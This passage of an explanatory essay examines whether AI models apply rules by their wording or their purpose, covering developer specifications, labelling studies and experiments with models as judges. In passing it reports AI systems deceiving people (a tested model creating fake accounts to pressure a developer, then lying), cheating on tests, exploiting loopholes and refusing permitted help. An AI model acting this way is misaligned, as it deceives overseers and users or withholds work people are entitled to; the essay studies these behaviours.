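The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a fairly weak penalty of $\lambda = 0.2$, a model that used to refuse half the time ends up as follows.

| How often the judge prefers refusal | New odds of refusing | How often the trained model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
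| 60% | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 70% | 69 to 1 | 99% |

If an AI judge favours the literal reading of a principle but gives some weight to the intended one, idealised training on its judgements would produce a model that almost always follows the literal reading. Real training only approximates this ideal, but it pushes the model in the same direction. Disagreement among AI judges over how to apply a written principle therefore matters more than it seems to, because the trained model may show little of its judge's uncertainty.

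In their first experiments, Anthropic's researchers found that when they let the AI judge reason step by step before giving its verdicts, it became nearly certain of most of them, so they capped its stated confidence at 60%. They also found that a model trained for too long could become harsh with users or add the same stock reassurances to its answers. They had earlier rewritten some principles to discourage accusatory replies.

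### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI described another method, deliberative alignment, in December 2024. It is for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The model itself learns the text of the specification and how to reason from it, whereas constitutional AI applies its principles mainly through the critic and the judge.

The developer first gives a model a request and the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, followed by an answer. A judge model that also has the specification discards the poor examples. The developer then removes the specification from the requests and trains the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the relevant rules without being shown them. Finally, the judge scores new answers against the specification, and the developer trains the model to get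 higher scores.

A model trained this way can reason about why a rule exists and whether that reason covers the case, which a bare preference for refusals doesn't encourage. But it has to recall the rules from training. If it recalls "no help with illegal activity" without the qualification two paragraphs later, it will apply a stricter rule than the one OpenAI wrote. And if the reasoning in the training examples is mostly a matter of matching requests to forbidden categories, the model will learn to reason that way along with learning the rules.

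In the final stage, OpenAI hides the chain of thought from the judge, because rewarding good-looking reasoning might teach a model to disguise its real reasons. The judge therefore cannot distinguish a model that refused to help a burglar because burglary hurts people from one that refused because it spotted the word "burglary". Both models get the same reward, and they behave differently only when a locked-out homeowner asks for help with her own front door.

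A model can also reason about a rule's purpose without acting on it. In the *Blind Refusal* experiments, models often recognised what was wrong with a rule and still refused to help.

### The new case

Developers concede that trained models do not fully follow the principles written for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its current models fall short of its latest specification, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help models learn the values as well as the specific principles.

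The shortfall can be large even when the wording is plain. Semafor describes safety tests in which the UK AI Security Institute observed Anthropic's Claude Mythos writing malicious code. The model then set up fake accounts to press a human developer to insert the code into a project, and told people it had been an innocent mistake. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive". The institute was testing the model's skill at cyberattack, so attacking was part of the assignment. But deceiving outsiders in this way breaches the constitution on either a narrow or a broad reading, so more careful interpretation would not have prevented it. As with CICERO, the system that won at Diplomacy by lying, a goal seems to have outweighed the training in honesty.

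### Letter and spirit in the developers' documents

The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec, dated 29 October 2026, reorganises the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. It requires models to understand what people intend and value instead of simply following instructions literally, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

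In an example Infobae gives from the document, a person comparing job offers has mentioned before that she likes predictable hours. The model may use this preference if it states the assumption and lets her correct it. This serves a similar purpose to the question that helped at the park gate, but the model doesn't have to stop and wait for an answer.

Thezvi also describes guidance that a model should cover all the likely meanings of an ambiguous request where it can. Under this guidance, the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary.

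OpenAI does not want the same looseness everywhere. In the Model Spec, every instruction has a level of authority, and the level determines what it takes to override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the edition of 27 October 2025, has five levels:

- **Root:** rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
- **System:** rules that only OpenAI can change.
- **Developer:** instructions from companies that build products on the model.
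- **User:** instructions from the person using it, along with defaults that the person can override explicitly.
- **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override.

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. She could not override a user-level default with such a hint. According to thezvi, the hierarchy is fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 edition.

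OpenAI did change the level of one principle, the guidance on controlling side effects that it added in September 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise this guidance as minimising irreversible actions and preferring those that cause little disruption. It states explicitly what the human mover took to be implied by her contract when she walked round the vase. In 2026, OpenAI moved the guidance from the root level to the user level. A hospital that urgently needs the boxes can now tell the robot to ignore the vase, but it has to do so explicitly. Thezvi regrets the change, but reports Claude Opus's view that it makes no practical difference.

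Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. According to Anthropic's announcement, any other training or instruction must be consistent with "both its letter and its underlying spirit". This rules out any guideline that satisfies only one of the two. The requirement doesn't settle what Claude should do when the constitution's own letter and spirit diverge. Where a passage is unclear, Anthropic asks Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given the text, Anthropic's stated reasons and Claude's understanding of Anthropic's wider intentions. Dworkin's imaginary judge Hercules reads the law in much the same way, and legal philosophers' doubts about him apply here too.

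The two companies therefore both reject bare literalism, but they differ in how they limit readings that go beyond the literal text. OpenAI ranks instructions, so a model may interpret a user's request generously as long as it doesn't conflict with the letter or the spirit of a higher-ranked rule. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement and character, with a few fixed prohibitions. Thezvi thinks the 2026 Model Spec widened this difference.

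### Obeying the law

The root-level rules in OpenAI's Model Spec cover breaking the law. The 2025 edition mentions it alongside catastrophic risks, physical harm and undermining the chain of command. Thezvi finds that the 2026 edition puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws" and exposing private information, and less on physical harm, and calls this a bad change.

Much depends on what "applicable" covers. If it covers every law still in the code, the model should not help a teenager in South Carolina find a pinball machine, and no user can override that restriction. If it covers only the laws that officials enforce, the model can help, but it will also ignore unenforced laws that protect people, which was the drawback of Boeglin's "rule-guided" system.

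The 2025 edition also sets inaction as the model's default when two root-level principles conflict. This is a sensible precaution for a chatbot, which can decline to answer, but it is less obviously safe for a system that controls something physical. For the park gate, inaction means staying shut, as the lift doors did in the story about the virus.

Anthropic gives the law less weight as a separate command. Its January 2026 constitution lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the many values Claude should weigh when a request might cause harm, along with others such as privacy and access to information. Claude can therefore conclude that an obsolete rule about pinball matters very little. Anthropic also wants conscience and professional decency to act as a backstop where the letter of the law would permit something morally catastrophic, or where the law itself deteriorates. The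 constitution thus addresses harmful conduct that no statute forbids, which a simple duty to obey the law would not cover.

This makes Claude less predictable, because a user can look up a statute but not how heavily Claude will weigh it. O'Keefe and colleagues, who want agents to refuse illegal orders reliably, would probably find OpenAI's arrangement more reassuring, particularly for agents that work for a government.

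### Enforcing norms against other people

A model can follow a law without having to enforce it on others. OpenAI's September 2025 revision added a section called "No other objectives", which allows a model to pursue only the goals that its instructions entail. The section specifically bars the model from enforcing laws or morality, for instance through whistleblowing or vigilantism.

Anthropic reaches a similar position by a different argument. Its constitution gives Claude a special responsibility not to cause harm itself, which is different from stepping in to prevent harms that nobody has asked it to address. Anthropic accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could in principle be right, but asks Claude to rule it out almost entirely for now. It gives three reasons: Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, mistakes would do serious harm, and society has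 no arrangements for AI whistleblowers.

So if the woman asks a chatbot for a route through the park, neither company wants the chatbot to report her to the warden, but both allow it to refuse to help. If every assistant she might use declines to plan the route, the by-law restricts her more than it did when the warden chose not to enforce it.

These limits also apply only to what a model does on its own initiative. The council has instructed the gate system to uphold the town's rules, so its instructions entail enforcing the by-law. A developer's ban on vigilantism doesn't protect the woman from a customer who orders the model to be strict. The way the model interprets that order might protect her. In the 2026 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI added principles that, in Infobae's summary, cover following the relevant social norms and helping people to understand, choose and act. A gate system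 that followed these principles would at least take into account that cyclists have used the avenue for years.

### Asking about facts and asking about violations

Whatever the developers' documents ask for, somebody has to judge particular answers and conduct against them. A developer could simplify this by asking people only about facts, such as whether a cargo bike is a vehicle and whether the woman brought it into the park, and having a program work out whether she broke the by-law. Since the by-law prohibits bringing a vehicle into the park, this ought to give the same answer as asking people directly whether she broke it.

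*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that people asked whether an item has the features a rule prohibits often answer differently from people asked whether it breaks the rule. The study used four simple codes modelled on real ones. Each listed three features, and an item broke the code if it had any of them.

| Code | Items | Features that break the code |
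|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | Photographs of outfits | High skin exposure; text or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt |
| School meal policy | Photographs of meals | High sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
| Apartment pet code | Photographs of dogs | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance |
| Forum guidelines | Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language |

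The researchers collected 2,000 items for each code, choosing ones in which at least one feature was arguably present. They recruited workers in the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and assigned them to different conditions. In the factual condition, people saw no rule and said whether each feature was present. The researchers then used these answers to work out whether the item broke the code. In the normative condition, people read the code, decided whether the item violated it, and marked the features that justified their decision. Twenty people labelled every item in each condition, for a total of 40,000 judgements per code in each.

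Labellers in the factual condition gave answers that implied more violations than labellers in the normative condition reported. On average, the share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. Labellers in the factual condition also reported 11 of the 12 features more often than those in the normative condition.

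Even a moderate gap can reverse a decision. Suppose 60% of labellers in the factual condition describe a dog as large, badly groomed or aggressive, but only 42% of those who have read the pet code think the dog violates it. A building manager who followed the majority would evict the dog based on the first set of answers and let it stay based on the second.

Balagopalan and colleagues also tested each item separately. The share of items with significantly different verdicts in the two conditions ranged from 3.5% of the comments to 37.8% of the meals. The gap was mostly larger where the facts were debatable. People can reasonably disagree about how short a skirt must be to count as short, for example, but not about whether a man is wearing a suit. Among meals whose features drew at least 20% disagreement from labellers in the factual condition, the share reached 63%.

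### What the labels do to a trained model

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items. They treated the verdicts of people who had read the code as the correct answers. The models, an image classifier called ResNet-50 and a text classifier called ALBERT, were small by current standards and could not hold a conversation.

Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate. They also had a higher rate of false positives under all four codes, meaning they more often reported a violation where people who knew the rule saw none. For comparison, the researchers deliberately degraded the better training data, and found that switching to factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40% label noise or removing 50 to 95% of the data.

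For the forum comments, changing the labels improved accuracy more than changing the model. Replacing ALBERT with the larger BERT raised accuracy by about 2% when both were trained on factual labels. Keeping ALBERT but training it on normative labels raised accuracy by about 5.5%. The exact figures are less reliable than those for the images because the results for comments varied a good deal between training runs.

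Developers had already used the factual approach. Balagopalan and colleagues give as examples a system that checks clothing on construction sites, tools that detect toxic comments and software that supervises online exams. They suspect the approach is standard practice, but concede that companies disclose too little about their labelling to prove it.

### The benefit of the doubt

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give whoever they are judging the benefit of the doubt. Wrongly finding that a dog breaks a building's rules may harm its owner, while wrongly calling the dog large only misdescribes it. A labeller therefore wants to be surer before reporting a violation, and treats a close call as compliance.

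They checked several other explanations:

- **Missing context.** "High skin exposure" might mean something different to people who know that the setting is an office. The researchers ran a third condition that asked about the features and mentioned the setting, but not the rule. Its answers still differed significantly from the normative ones under all four codes. For meals and dogs, adding the context made no significant difference at all.
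- **Vague features.** Words such as "large" invite disagreement, but that alone would affect both conditions equally. It doesn't explain why the answers shift in one direction.
- **Negative wording.** Asking whether an item complied with the code, instead of whether it violated it, made no significant difference.
- **Order of questions.** People might see the facts differently once they have committed themselves to a verdict. Asking about the features first made no significant difference either.
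- **Who took part.** The gap remained when the researchers controlled for demographic differences between the groups.
- **Prejudice.** Bias against a protected group could distort judgements of people's clothes, but it is an unlikely explanation for judgements of lunches and dogs, where the gap was largest.

The researchers checked wording and order on only part of the data. The benefit of the doubt remains an interpretation, since they did not measure how much harm people thought a wrong verdict would do. The codes were invented and the verdicts had no real consequences, so the experiment cannot show how lenient people would be with a real neighbour. Mechanical Turk workers may also be more alike in their judgements than the general public.

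Leniency may also not be the right standard. A school might want its meal policy applied strictly and regard the factual labels as the accurate ones. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether a judge should establish the facts and then apply the rule, or reach a verdict and then justify it. They point out that juries don't usually report their factual findings before deciding on guilt, and that many officials give reasons only if someone challenges the decision.

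Still, the result places some of a legal system's leniency in the judgment of whether a rule was broken, before anyone decides whether to enforce it. A police officer who ignores a slightly speeding driver knows that the driver broke the rule and decides to let it go. The labellers could not excuse a violation, but they applied the rule more leniently when deciding whether one had occurred. A system trained on "just the facts" would therefore lose that leniency before any question of discretion arose.

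The practical advice is to train and test a system on the kind of judgement it will have to make, and to disclose the questions the labellers answered. For a language model, this applies to how the developer instructs the AI judge. Asking whether an answer violates a principle resembles the normative condition, while a checklist of features resembles the factual one. Experiments with human labellers and small classifiers can't establish that an AI judge would show the same gap. The judge may have learned people's leniency from their writing, or it may apply the definition of a large dog the same way even when someone could lose their dog. A developer could find out by giving the same judge both sets of questions about the same 2,000 dogs.

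## Experiments on whether models follow the text or the purpose

OpenAI and Anthropic both reject purely literal readings in their documents, but only tests can show which standard a finished model applies. Some researchers gave models everyday rules, like the ban on shoes, with cases that break only the text or only the purpose, and found that models weigh the two much as people do. Others asked models to decide legal cases that real judges had already decided, and the models followed the law more strictly than the judges had. The two findings may still be consistent.

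### Guide dogs and parrots

Nunes and colleagues ran five experiments on 13 models, in a paper they revised in August 2026. They began with four rules from earlier research on people: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting of wild animals. Each rule came with its purpose and four cases. For example, the restaurant bans dogs so that pets won't disturb customers. Joe brings an unruly dog, which breaks the text and defeats the purpose. Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog, which breaks only the text. Bill brings a naughty monkey, which defeats only the purpose. Steve has dinner with his colleagues and does neither. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that each person broke the rule.

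These cases were already online, so a model might have remembered the published answers. The researchers therefore wrote a matching set, with a squawking parrot in place of the monkey, and it went online only after the models' training data ended. Each of 115 people received one of the two sets, as did each run of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, with 240 separate runs per model. The table shows how many points a violation added to the rating.

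| Effect on the 1-to-7 rating | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the text, people | 3.08 | 2.78 |
| Breaking the text, range across the four models | 3.08 to 4.2 | 2.62 to 3.54 |
| Defeating the purpose, range across the four models | 1.7 to 2.56 | 2.43 to 3.19 |

Both the text of a rule and its purpose affected the judgments of people and of every model. On the new cases, the models gave purpose more weight and text less, and people also relied on the text slightly less. The researchers had not expected this, because they had tried to make the new cases equivalent to the old ones. They suggest that the models and the people both responded to some subtle difference between the two sets.

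Memorization could explain part of the shift. People who judged the published cases in earlier research relied heavily on the text, so a model that had partly memorized those results would rely more on the text in the old cases than in the new ones. But memorized answers can't explain why text and purpose had such large effects on cases the models had never seen. The new cases reuse the same four rules and the same layout, so they show that models can handle new examples of a familiar type of problem, and a tax code would be a much harder test.

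### A high correlation and what it hides

The second experiment used newer and cheaper models, the kind courts or companies might run in large numbers: Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Nunes and colleagues varied the standing instructions given before the questions, and sometimes reversed the scale so that 1 meant strong agreement. A model that simply answered "6" whenever a rule was broken would have failed on the reversed scale. Text and purpose still affected the answers in every version, but text always had the larger effect, with estimates from 1.75 to 2.72, against 0.8 to 1.19 for purpose.

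The researchers also measured how closely each model's average ratings followed people's. The median correlation was about 0.91, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. The lowest was 0.775, for GPT-5 Mini.

These figures sound better than they are, because half of the cases are easy. Everyone agrees about Joe's unruly dog and Steve's dinner, and that agreement alone can produce a high correlation. Here are some invented ratings:

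| Case | People's average | Model's average |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks text and purpose | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Breaks only the text | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Breaks only the purpose | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Breaks neither | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The correlation between these columns is 0.93, yet the model's answers differ from people's on both hard cases. People tend to judge that the guide dog breaks the rule and the monkey doesn't, while the model's answers lean the opposite way on both. The separate effects of text and purpose are therefore better evidence than the correlation, and they show real models leaning the same way as people.

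The models' ratings also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, ratings of the same case typically had a standard deviation of 1.16 points among people, compared with 0.59 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.57 for GPT-4o. For some cases, some models gave the same rating every time. The researchers had adjusted each model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choices are, to try to match the spread in people's answers.

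Low variation makes a model more predictable, but it hides disagreement among people. If 60% of residents think that a cargo bike breaks the park rule, 60 out of 100 wardens might turn the woman away. But 100 copies of a gate system could all turn her away, and nobody watching would guess that residents were closely divided.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped a run when a model failed an attention check, and they discarded answers they could not read clearly. This left about 61% of the answers that Gemini 3 Flash could have given. The other three models lost far fewer, so Gemini's results are the least reliable of the four.

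### Telling a model to hurry

In the 2023 research that Nunes and colleagues built on, people gave more weight to a rule's text and less to its purpose when they had to wait before answering. Some had to answer within 4 seconds, and others had to wait 15 seconds first. Breaking the text raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Defeating the purpose raised it by 39 points in the hurried group and 24 in the delayed group. The usual explanation is that people have a quick moral reaction to an action, and a pause lets them suppress it and consider the rule's wording. The people who waited also had to write a short justification, which may have encouraged them to stick to the text.

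An instruction to hurry can't have this effect on a model that answers with a single number, since it does the same amount of computation either way. The researchers told models in some runs that they would have only 4 seconds, and in others that they must reflect for 15 seconds. They reasoned that a model that had memorised the human results would copy the human pattern, while one that understood the task would ignore the irrelevant instruction.

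GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 ignored it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus did not. The answers Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus gave to the two hard kinds of case also differed considerably from each other.

| Share of answers finding a violation | Only the text broken | Only the purpose defeated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to hurry | 54% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, told to reflect | 70% | 49% |
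| Claude 3 Opus, told to hurry | 89% | 18% |
| Claude 3 Opus, told to reflect | 98% | 24% |

Claude 3 Opus came close to following the text alone. It tended to find a violation in nearly every case that broke only the rule's text, such as the guide dog, and no violation in most cases that broke only its purpose, such as the monkeys. Gemini 1.5 Pro treated the two kinds of case almost alike when told to hurry. Both models relied more on the text when told to reflect, as people do, but Claude also gave slightly more weight to the purpose, which people did not.

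The instruction affected all the newer, smaller models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash changed in the same direction as people. Unlike people, Qwen 3 and GPT-5 Mini gave purpose more weight when told to reflect. But these effects often disappeared when the researchers reworded the standing instructions or changed the scale, while the effects of text and purpose never did.

The researchers concede that the two models that copied people may have memorised the pattern. The models may also have been role-playing, because some of the standing instructions told the model that it was a participant in a study, and a good imitation of a hurried participant would include a hurried person's judgements. The experiment can't show whether a model was repeating the published result or drawing on what it had learned about how people behave when rushed.

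### Giving a model more time to reason

Researchers can actually give a reasoning model more time by letting it write more before it answers. In their last experiment, Nunes and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B) at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 60 runs for each model at each level.

For three of the models, extra effort made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 became less literal as effort increased. Breaking the text raised its rate of finding violations by about 79 percentage points at low effort, 76 at medium and 69 at high. GPT-OSS also moved towards purpose, and it found fewer violations at medium and high effort than at low. People, by contrast, move towards the text when they have to pause.

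The researchers conclude that models usually apply a rule fluently, as people do, without having to work out the answer. That fits the results, though 60 runs might miss a small effect. The results also suggest that a developer can't count on longer reasoning to make a literal model sensible, since Sonnet 5 was still mostly guided by the text at its highest reasoning setting.

In a small exploratory sample of their written reasoning, the models tended to focus on the text, even in cases where only the purpose had been violated, and they rarely mentioned the purpose. Yet purpose clearly affected their answers in the main experiment. Anyone who audited such a model by reading its reasoning might think it follows the text more strictly than it does.

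### Models as judges

These habits matter to courts. Surveys suggest that most U.S. federal judges use AI in some capacity, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a University of Chicago Law School report of a 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner. The American Arbitration Association, which runs private dispute resolution, has developed a platform that uses AI to help settle disputes.

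Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran tested models on cases that other researchers had already given to judges. In the earlier of these experiments, reported in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 32 U.S. federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal. The appeal was a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers varied whether precedent supported the lower court. They also varied whether the papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which should have had no bearing on the legal question.

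The precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the lower court's decision, but the rate at which they upheld it differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendant's character.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal and compared its decisions with those of 31 of the judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and the defendant's character did not, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, and reported "little success" in the January 2025 version of the paper and "no success" in the October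 revision. They call the model a formalist, meaning that it decides by the applicable rule alone, without regard to sympathy.

If the human judges were assigned evenly, only about 16 saw each defendant, so a few decisions could account for much of the gap. A larger experiment did not find the same tendency to favor sympathetic parties.

### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In that larger experiment, Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a case about a car accident. The judge sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota and had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied, which lawyers call a choice-of-law question. Klerman and Spamann varied the state where the judge sat, the state where the accident happened and the parties lived, and whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic. The court's location mattered because one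 state had a fixed rule for choosing between the laws and the other had a looser standard.

The researchers found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard did, and no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. Klerman and Spamann reported in their working paper that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The judges apparently did so because they thought an injured person should be fully compensated, whichever party was more likeable.

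Posner and Saran gave this case to GPT-5 for *Silicon Formalism* (2026). The model made no errors and applied the correct state's law every time, whether it was given a rule or a standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also applied the correct law every time, but some of the other models made errors. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner, in his lecture, contrasted the models' consistency with the judges' varied outcomes and occasional mistakes of fact or law.

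| | Did the law or precedent affect the decision? | Did sympathy? |
|---|---|---|
| **War crimes appeal** | | |
| Federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes |
| Law students | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |
| **Car accident** | | |
| Federal judges | Weak evidence at best | No evidence |
| GPT-5 | Yes, it followed the law every time | No |

Posner and Saran count as an error any departure from the result that the law on its face requires, though they acknowledge that a judge who departs from it under a standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows. The score therefore measures adherence to the most straightforward reading of the law. GPT-5's perfect record doesn't prove that it judges better than the 61 federal judges. Posner and Saran leave that question open, and Posner asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

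### Why the two sets of results differ

GPT-4o appears in both lines of research, so a difference between models can't fully explain the different findings. Nunes and colleagues found that it responds to a rule's purpose, and Posner and Saran found that it is a formalist. Both can be true because sympathy for a party is different from a rule's purpose. The purpose of a ban on dogs is relevant to whether it should apply to a guide dog. But a war crimes defendant's good character has nothing to do with whether the lower court read the law correctly, so a strict purposivist would ignore it just as a strict textualist would.

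GPT-4o also favoured the text in the everyday cases. In the time-pressure experiment, the F statistic, which grows with the size and reliability of an effect, was 2,201 for text and 165 for purpose, compared with 1,083 and 419 for people. The gap was much larger for the model, so its behaviour as a judge is less surprising than the correlations suggest.

The choice of human comparison also matters. Nunes and colleagues compared models with ordinary people, while Posner and Saran compared them with experienced judges. Judges may not be the only people who differ from models, though. Law students resembled GPT-4o, but in six other experiments with about 50,000 decisions, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were much more rigid than the laypeople and legal professionals (including judges) who were given the same vignettes. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law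 and disregarded the law when told to decide by justice, while people balanced the two under either instruction.

This suggests that the instruction explains much of the disagreement. A model asked whether Derek broke the rule is free to consider the rule's purpose, while one told that it is a judge who must apply the law may assume it can't consider anything else. In the same experiments, asking a model to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would decide, made it somewhat less rigid, though still more rigid than people. At the park gate, the same model might therefore behave very differently when told to "uphold the town's rules" than when told to "be fair to visitors", and neither instruction would lead it to balance the two as a human warden does.

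Posner blames the training data, because models learn law from published opinions, in which judges give what he calls the "official story" of their decisions. The war crimes experiment supports this account of opinions, since the judges who were influenced by the defendant's character left it out of their reasons. A model trained on such opinions would learn that sympathy plays no part in judges' decisions. But none of these experiments varied a model's training data, so his explanation remains a plausible guess.

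Another difference is that Nunes and colleagues told the models the purpose of every rule, so these experiments don't show whether a model would look for a purpose it hadn't been given. Researchers could test this with the park by-law. One group of models would see the ban with its reason, another would see only the words, and a third would have access to the council minutes but no instruction to read them. If models in the third group turned the cargo bike away without opening the minutes, their ability to apply a stated purpose would do little to help the woman at the gate.

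### Errors in applying the letter

A model that gives priority to the text can still get the text wrong. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested this with rules that leave almost nothing to interpret. The *Bluebook*, the standard American manual of legal citation, has more than 500 pages of rules on matters such as how to abbreviate the name of a court. One rule requires a lawyer who combines the signal "e.g." with another signal to italicize the comma before "e.g." but not the comma after it.

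The researchers compiled 2,058 questions, mostly from legal writing textbooks and the footnotes of the *Harvard Law Review*. In the main test of 914 questions, the model received complete and accurate information about a source and had to write the citation. Six leading models got it exactly right 42.6% of the time on average, ranging from 22.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 51.3% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers ran the models without extended reasoning, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results with it on. In a separate experiment with five law reviews, a reasoning model scored far below the average student competing to become an editor.

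The models made errors partly because they were working from memory. When the researchers gave them the rules, accuracy rose, but only to 63.1%. Accuracy was highest, at up to 85.5%, when a model picked out the elements of the citation and an ordinary computer program arranged them according to the rules.

These scores may differ from GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident because the tasks differ. The judge's question had two possible answers, while a citation is correct only if every part of it is. If a citation depended on ten separate rules and a model applied each one correctly 92% of the time, only about 43% of its citations would be perfect. Similarly, a statute may require an application for a benefit to satisfy a dozen conditions, and a system that is good at judging each one could still get many applications wrong.

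Dahl and Martínez see this as a warning for proposals to build AI systems that follow the law, since citation rules are about as explicit as rules get. The warning is partly justified, but their test is stricter than most laws. It counts a comma in the wrong typeface as a failure, though such a comma rarely stops anyone from finding the source. Other errors do defeat the purpose of a citation. Dahl and Martínez describe a lawyer at Latham & Watkins who gave a chatbot a source's correct title, year and link and asked it only to format the citation. The chatbot returned the wrong title and authors, and she filed the citation in court.

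If a town built its gate like the combined system, with a model reporting the facts and a program applying the by-law, people could face the same harsher verdicts that came from labellers who saw only the facts. The combined system succeeds with citations because nobody minds if a program treats a footnote strictly.

### Answers that depend on the question

A model's reading of an unclear law may also depend on how someone asks about it. Legal scholars use the term "generative interpretation" for having a model interpret a contract or statute. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique of this practice, describes the results as "plausible-seeming answers".

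Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, asked models to interpret legal language and varied the format of the question. Changing the format sometimes led the models to give very different answers. Their answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements, and the correlation varied widely between models and between versions of the question. The researchers warn against putting much trust in the models' answers.

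That is far from a median of 0.91, probably because Nunes and colleagues designed their cases to differ sharply in text and purpose. For example, a dog clearly falls under a restaurant's ban on dogs, and the vignette gives the reason for the ban. Disputes over what a word covers lack this clarity, so small changes in the question can change the answer. The everyday cases show that models have a stable grasp of what counts towards breaking a rule, but not that they can settle what an unclear rule means, which is where lawyers most want help.

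Newer models may be more consistent, but they could also become less representative of people. Nunes and colleagues cite *Sense and Sensitivity*, a 2026 paper by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider. According to its title, reasoning models are more robust in a legal interpretation task but can diverge from the human consensus.

Different models can also give consistent but opposite advice. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked five models whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable opportunity if the other side would be fully compensated. Some legal economists approve of such a breach because nobody ends up worse off, while other people think promises should be kept anyway. Their summary for Vanderbilt Law School covers 158,388 pieces of advice. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the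 time.

GPT-5 was also the model that never departed from the law in the car accident case. Its advice on contracts is consistent with this, because the law lets a person break a contract and pay damages. But a client who asked both models would get opposite advice, and each model would give its advice consistently. Rizner and Krzus also found that telling a model to act as an attorney pushed some families of models towards breach and others away from it. They conclude that a court or firm that buys a model is also choosing a philosophy of contract law, even if it doesn't intend to.

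### Loopholes, and the difference between judging and acting

Someone who exploits a loophole follows the words of a rule but defeats its purpose, as Bill does with his monkey. Nunes and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Murthy and others as evidence that models can distinguish this from outright rule-breaking about as well as people can. The models in that paper are now old, and recognising a loophole in a story is a fairly modest skill.

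A model that understands what a user wants may still use a loophole. In the experiment with the gold rings, Llama-3.1-70B knew that the user wanted more than one but usually handed over only one. That experiment comes closest to directly comparing judging and acting, since it tested the same model on both what the words meant and what it would do.

The vignettes leave out most of what makes acting harder than judging. A model that judges Derek's guide dog has nothing to gain from either answer. It already has the rule and the reason for it, and only has to give a number. A delivery robot approaching the park has a parcel to deliver on time. It must notice the sign, recognise that it might apply to robots, and consider its purpose unprompted. The robot could fail at any of these steps even if it would judge another robot's conduct correctly.

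Models' answers to general questions about values are an unreliable guide to their conduct for a similar reason. Nunes and colleagues cite earlier research in which the values models expressed in the abstract were sometimes unrelated to their judgements of particular cases. If a model shows this mismatch, its judgements may also fail to predict what it does when it has a goal of its own to meet.

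Models that act can also err in either direction, by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests, or by refusing, as models did in the *Blind Refusal* experiments. A town could ask the model whether the woman had broken the by-law, but it would learn more about whether its gate would let the cargo bike through by connecting the model to a gate, giving it the council's actual instructions and sending a cargo bike up the avenue.

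## Whether a model can tell what the public accepts

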